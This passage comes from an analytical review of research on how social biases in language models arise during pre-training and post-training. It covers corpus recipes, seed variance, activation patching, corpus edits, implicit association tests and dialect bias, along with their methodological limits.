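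In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (October 2026) tracked this lean through the stages of Olmo 3's training. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model a worker's occupation and education, had it write a story, and used a classifier to identify the character's gender. Even the base model wrote female characters more often than labor statistics would suggest for nearly all of 84 occupations. Thaler and colleagues found the opposite for the older base model. Gadhia and colleagues didn't count genders in the pre-training corpus, so the difference could come from the newer text, the different prompts or something in how the model learned.

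Each stage of post-training increased the lean toward female characters. Across 15 closely studied occupations, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If the base model made half of the workers in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76 percent. The ranking of occupations remained stereotypical, with secretaries and nurses most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics least likely.

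Overall frequencies in the fine-tuning data don't explain the change. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. This counts against the idea that a model simply reproduces overall frequencies, because fine-tuning on example answers normally minimizes the same kind of loss as pre-training. The relevant frequencies are those in similar contexts. If the fine-tuning data mention male scientists mostly in answers about history, and invented scientists in stories are mostly women, a model could learn both patterns and follow the second when it writes a story. Repeating the counts on only the story requests in the data would test this.

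A model can write more female characters and still treat women and men unequally in its stories. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content after each post-training stage than in the base model. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, and not significantly more varied after the later stages.

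Counting words in a model's output can also miss associations that the model has learned but seldom expresses. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined how several open-weight models internally represent a user's expertise. A user's gender, race and social class affected this representation even when tests of the models' answers found no difference between groups. Altering the representation directly changed the models' answers and hiring decisions.

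## What changes when the data or the training changes

Women's share of mechanics in OLMo 7B's writing follows their share in Dolma, but that alone doesn't show that changing Dolma would change the model. As with political slant, the model might match another English web corpus almost as well. Similarly, if one model writes about fewer female mechanics than another, their corpora may be the reason, but the models probably also differ in size, length of training and post-training.

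An experiment can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the rest the same. It also has to allow for chance, because two models trained on the same text get different bias scores when their training starts from different random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A gap of that size between two models is therefore weak evidence that their data caused it.

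### When bias appears during pre-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most of the tests compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences from StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs.

In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps (6.82 percent of pre-training, or about 270 billion tokens). They then stayed fairly level through the rest of pre-training and through post-training.

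To find out whether these preferences follow the corpus, the team calculated for each test item

$$\Delta = \text{PMI}(\text{group}, \text{stereotyped word}) - \text{PMI}(\text{group}, \text{other word})$$

One item compares "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with the same sentence using "diligent". If "lazy" appears within 40 words of "Italy" three times as often as "diligent" does, but is twice as common in the whole corpus, then $\Delta$ is $\log_2(3/2)$, or about 0.58, a modest association in the direction of the stereotype.

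Yahia and colleagues then correlated $\Delta$ with the model's preferences across all the items, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in untrained models but consistently positive from step 2,000 onward in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. For OLMo 2 1B, step 2,000 is about a thousandth of the way through pre-training. Post-training largely preserved the correlation.

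Since the untrained models lacked the correlation, training must have created it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a finished model alone, but it doesn't show what training on a different corpus would have produced. The team also found that bias scores rose with scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with overall correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. This adds little evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

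The scores of untrained models also show that 50 percent isn't a reliable neutral point. The table gives the share of CrowS-Pairs items on which Pythia 1B assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

| Type of bias | Pairs | Before training | After pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| Race or color | 508 | 43.9% | 54.7% |
| Religion | 111 | 27.0% | 39.6% |
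| Sexual orientation | 93 | 21.5% | 46.2% |
| Disability | 65 | 44.6% | 78.5% |
| **All ten types** | **1,677** | **43.6%** | **55.9%** |

An untrained model has learned nothing about any group. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so its score depends on how the sentences break into tokens. During training, Pythia's religion score rose by almost 13 points and its gender score barely moved, although the trained model's scores would usually be read as showing bias about gender and a lean against stereotypes about religion. The untrained score is an imperfect baseline because tokenization affects scores less once a model has learned the language, but a gender score of 58 percent is still poor evidence that Pythia learned a gender stereotype.

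BBQ can miss bias in small models. The answers of OLMo 2 1B and 7B were strongly skewed toward particular letters, even after post-training. BBQ spreads its stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" answers evenly across the letters, so a model that always answers A gets a bias score near zero whatever associations it has learned.

### Twenty-five data recipes

Yahia and colleagues tested the effect of the corpus using 25 models from DataDecide, a collection in which only the training data vary. Each model has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Five of the training sets mix Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions.

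| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (only Dolma 1.7) | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

The team emphasizes that the StereoSet scores don't rise or fall steadily, and that one mixture scored higher than either corpus alone. But the 95 percent confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the differences among the five StereoSet scores could be due to chance. The CrowS-Pairs scores do rise steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline. Five scores would consistently rise or fall about one time in 60 by chance. This suggests a small effect, though with this many recipes some such patterns will appear by chance.

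This comparison has only one model per recipe, so the random seed could account for many of the differences. To measure the seed's effect, Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in seed.

| | Range across 10 seeds | Standard deviation | Range across 25 recipes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 48.8–52.8% | 1.21 | 52.0–59.8% | 1.77 |
| StereoSet | 56.6–59.5% | 0.84 | 59.4–63.7% | 1.14 |

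If seeds affect the DataDecide models as much as these smaller ones, they would account for about half of the variance between recipes. Seeds can matter far more for single types of bias. Scores for physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs varied by 19.4 points across seeds, because that type has only 72 pairs and different results on 14 of them are enough to produce the gap.

Keeping the top tenth of documents by DCLM's quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on a mix of RefinedWeb and other Common Crawl text, but lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect depends on the corpus. They may be right, but the decrease could easily be chance, since two runs that differ only in their seed would typically differ by about 1.7 points. The same filter raised the StereoSet score on both corpora.

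One recipe, which kept only the top 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline as ranked by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, stood out by lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15 to 52.00 percent, about four times the typical difference between seeds. The StereoSet score fell by about two points. A large enough change to the data can therefore probably change a bias score, but that doesn't mean the filtered text represents people better. The FineWeb-Edu corpus, built with the same classifier, has the lowest share of African American Language (AAL) of the twelve corpora that Deas and colleagues examined, and neither test would detect if AAL were missing.

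The recipes also had similar bias profiles. For example, all 25 models scored higher on disability than on sexual orientation. The test sentences may explain part of this similarity, since Pythia showed the same order even before training.

### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside models with a technique called activation patching. They begin with a clean run, in which the model reads a sentence such as the one about Italy. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Italy", so that it can no longer reliably tell which group the sentence is about. In a patched run, they repeat the corrupted run but restore one internal state from the clean run. If the preference for the stereotyped sentence returns, that state helped produce it. Their measure is

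$$\text{NIE} = \frac{L_{\text{restored}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $L$ is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. A value of 1 means that restoring the state brings the whole preference back, and 0 means that it does nothing.

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the clean preference was 0.241, and noise reduced it to 0.145. Restoring the state for the group word at the first layer gave an NIE of 0.70, or a preference of about 0.212. But noise removed only about 40 percent of the clean preference. Either it didn't hide the group completely, or the model gives many of the stereotyped words a higher probability no matter whom the sentence is about. In the second case, part of what StereoSet measures is unrelated to the group.

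The team then took states from a base model and inserted them into its post-trained version, and vice versa, using small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Swapping the source changed the NIE by at most 0.024 at the first layer, and the curves for later layers were also similar. The strength of the preferences changed more. Post-training clearly strengthened the preference in three of nine comparisons (three models and three types of bias), by 8 to 14 percent, and clearly weakened it in none.

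These results fit the view that post-training leaves learned associations in place, but some interchangeability is unsurprising because post-training changed the models' weights very little. The typical similarity between matching sets of weights was at least 0.987 in all three families, where 1 means the same direction. The test is also weakest at the first layer, where a state mostly records which word the model has just read.

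The models in the study had at most 13 billion parameters, and the patching used models of 1 to 1.5 billion. Larger models may respond differently to post-training. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues similarly conclude that post-training reduces the gender bias a model expresses but not the bias in its internal representations.

### Editing what the corpus says about a group

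The DataDecide recipes change thousands of things about a corpus at once, whereas an edit can target one group. In 2023, Pythia's developers swapped pronouns in a model's training text to test how the frequency of gendered words affects the model. Yahia and colleagues note that this work covered only gender and only pre-training, so it did not show how such an edit affects other groups.

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) asked whether editing a corpus removes harmful associations or only moves them. They edited English Wikipedia in three ways, using six groups (women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims). They deleted sentences that a classifier had flagged as stereotypes of one group, deleted every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapped mentions of paired groups. They then trained two very small models, TinyBERT and GPT-2, on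 the edited text, starting both from scratch and from already trained versions.

Stereotype scores usually fell for the targeted group but often rose for other groups. Deleting stereotypes about men increased stereotyping of women in TinyBERT but reduced stereotyping of both genders in GPT-2. Deleting stereotypes about either gender increased stereotyping of Muslims in GPT-2. Swapping mentions of Black and white people increased stereotyping of Christians in TinyBERT, even though the swap shouldn't change how a corpus describes Christians.

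Zheng and colleagues also further trained one larger model, Llama 2 7B, on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention women. The table gives StereoSet scores.

| Group | Original model | After further training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.72 | 66.30 | −4.42 |
| Men | 65.48 | 65.01 | −0.47 |
| Black people | 64.14 | 65.43 | +1.29 |
| White people | 67.70 | 65.12 | −2.58 |
| Christians | 69.75 | 71.03 | +1.28 |
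| Muslims | 59.50 | 55.50 | −4.00 |

They read the increases for Black people and Christians as side effects that persist in large models. The table only weakly supports this reading. The score for Muslims fell almost as much as the score for women, although the edit had nothing to do with Islam, so training on any Wikipedia text might have produced much of the change. The table has no copy of Llama 2 trained on unedited Wikipedia to rule this out. Görge and colleagues included such a control in their experiment, and training on unedited text accounted for all of the apparent improvement on the established tests.

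The side effects could also be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues used a single seed throughout and ask readers to treat their results as directional trends. Across the ten seeds of Pythia 410M, StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 1.10 points for race and 2.74 for religion. Scores probably vary less when one existing model is trained further, but increases of 1.3 points are still small. The team describes the side effects as unpredictable and found almost no trace of them in how the models' attention flowed between words, which is also what we would expect from noise.

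Still, it is reasonable to worry that editing a corpus for one group can affect others. Deleting sentences that mention women, for example, also removes some text about Muslims, because some of those sentences are about Muslim women. Anyone who edits a corpus for one group should also measure the effect on other groups, using several training seeds and a control model trained on the unedited text.

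### Swapping the post-training data

Developers usually can't afford to pre-train a large model several times, but they can fine-tune it repeatedly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used repeated fine-tuning to compare the influence of the two stages. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, using three seeds for each combination. Models should have similar biases when they share instruction data if those data determine the biases, or when they share a base model if pre-training does.

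They measured 32 cognitive biases. Most are errors of reasoning rather than views about groups, but stereotyping is among them. One is the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to elicit the bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

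Models with the same base model had more similar biases. When researchers grouped the models by base model, the average distance between models in different groups was 12 percent greater than within groups. The difference was 4 percent when they grouped the models by instruction data and 1 percent when they grouped them randomly. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by other developers showed the same pattern.

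Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases, but in their results fine-tuning plays a larger part than that suggests. Both base models scored close to zero on a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. After fine-tuning on its own instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the team swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the base model. But the bias barely showed before fine-tuning, so testing only the base models would have mostly missed it.

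"Pre-training" is also a broad category here, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in training text. The experiment shows that something about the base model matters, but not whether it is the corpus.

### Stories before and after post-training

Stories written by Olmo 3 seem to contradict the finding that bias levels off early. Gadhia and colleagues found that the stories leaned toward female characters, and that this lean grew with each stage of post-training. On sentence tests, by contrast, post-training made little difference to OLMo 2's results.

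StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs probably measure something different from tests that ask a model to write a story. They present isolated sentences like those on a web page, while post-training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, including requests for stories. Neither kind of test is a good substitute for the other, so a developer whose product writes stories should include story requests in its testing.

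Some of the increase in the odds after the first stage may come from a change in the prompt, which makes the size of that shift less certain. Gadhia and colleagues couldn't give the base model an instruction, so they gave it a first-person description that ended with the opening of a story. They asked the post-trained versions to write a story about someone else. The three post-trained versions received the same kind of prompt, so comparing them is fairer. From the first to the last, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.4, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

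Regard for the characters in the stories also fell after every stage of post-training, though less for women than for men when the prompt stated the character's gender. Occupation affected regard more than gender did. Averaged over the stages, teachers received the highest regard and mechanics the lowest, with a gap of 2.15 standard deviations. The base model's gap between women and men was only 0.20, in women's favor. A university degree raised regard by 0.54. An audit limited to gender would miss the much larger differences in regard by occupation and education.

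### Passing explicit tests

Post-training can also teach a model to give unbiased answers to questions about bias without removing the underlying associations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with GPT-4, which seemed unbiased on BBQ. The model correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer.

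They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the same psychological test that inspired the WEAT for word embeddings. Their version needs only a model's answers. It gives the model two words for groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of other words, and asks it to write one of the two group words after each. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{girl},\text{humanities})}{N(\text{girl})} + \frac{N(\text{boy},\text{science})}{N(\text{boy})} - 1$$

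where $N(\text{girl})$ is the number of words that the model paired with "girl", and $N(\text{girl},\text{humanities})$ is the number of those from the humanities. In one reply, GPT-4 paired seven subjects with each gender. Five of the girls' subjects were in the humanities and five of the boys' were in science or mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. With "black" and "white", it assigned all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", for a score of 1.

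Tests of eight post-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to show stronger biases. Some results contradicted the stereotype, with the models associating gay people with positive words.

The test forces a choice between two words and allows no neutral answer, so it may exaggerate how much an association matters. The words "black" and "white" may also distort the results, because English speakers link black with gloom and mourning for reasons that needn't involve race. Bai and colleagues found smaller effects when they used typical African and European family names instead, which suggests that the color words account for part of the perfect score.

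A second test therefore asked the models to make decisions. In one prompt, a model invents profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive jobs. The models refused about a fifth of these decision prompts but none of the word-list prompts.

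Comparing two people seems to bring out the bias. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its decisions were less biased, though some bias remained. It mostly approved of a female student studying science, but when it had to divide science and the humanities between a woman and a man, it tended to assign science to the man. A company that tests a hiring assistant on one applicant at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when the assistant compares two.

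GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. But the team gave both tasks in a single prompt, so the model may have stayed consistent with what it had just written. This result therefore doesn't show whether associations predict decisions made in a separate conversation.

### Dialect as a hidden cue

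Linguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted this technique for language models. They showed models tweets with the same meaning in either African American Language or standard English, and asked them to describe the writer. According to the summary of their results in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect implied the writer's race.

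The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. This would make sense if people had rated many answers that mention race but few that merely respond to a dialect. Post-training could also make matters worse for dialect speakers. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often prefer White Mainstream English to AAL.

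As with hiring decisions, comparison seems to matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of equivalent tweets either separately or together, and found more dialect bias when the writers were rated together.

### Retests on newer models

Later studies repeated the word association test on newer models and found similar results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked directly, but in most categories the models paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

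*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. One experiment, unrelated to social groups, used words with positive or negative semantic prosody, meaning that they tend to appear in positive or negative contexts although they aren't clearly good or bad themselves. The models rated the two kinds of word about equally when asked directly, but in an association test they still tended to match positive-prosody words with pleasant words and negative-prosody words with unpleasant ones.

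That result makes it more plausible that the test picks up co-occurrence in training text, since nobody has a social reason to be prejudiced against such words. It is also a reason to be cautious about calling every association a prejudice. The study's title suggests that having models reason before they answer is a partial remedy, which reduces implicit social bias only selectively.

All the models in these retests date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since changed their post-training and now routinely have models reason before answering, so current assistants may do better, but tests that older models already passed can't show that current ones have improved.

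### Change the data or correct the model later?

Yahia and colleagues argue that reducing bias effectively requires changes during pre-training, and Itzhak and colleagues also favor that stage. Their reason is that biases appear early and persist. If post-training teaches a model to avoid certain answers but leaves its associations in place, those associations can still affect its answers on tasks that post-training didn't cover, such as assigning workshops to a couple.

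However, we can't infer when developers can change an association from when a model learns it. OLMo 2's scores may have stayed level after the first 6.82 percent of pre-training because early associations are hard to undo, or because the remaining text contained the same associations. Feng and colleagues shifted small models' political positions by training them on partisan text after ordinary pre-training, so later text can make a difference. Replacing part of OLMo 2's corpus after step 130,000 would help separate the two explanations.

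Yahia and colleagues' recipes are the best evidence on what changing the corpus achieves, and most of them produced similar scores. Targeted edits lowered some scores, but the evidence that they left other groups unaffected is poor. It may well be that bias comes mainly from pre-training and that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove it there. Many developers couldn't use such a method anyway, because they build on someone else's base model.

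Post-training is cheaper than pre-training and visibly changes what users read, but it can overcorrect, as the surplus of female characters shows. For now, it is probably the better stage for correcting a specific, known behavior, if developers test the behavior itself rather than the model's answers to questions about bias. Pre-training is the better stage for filling gaps that later training can't easily fill, such as a dialect that filters have almost removed. Keeping that text is justified even if no bias score improves.
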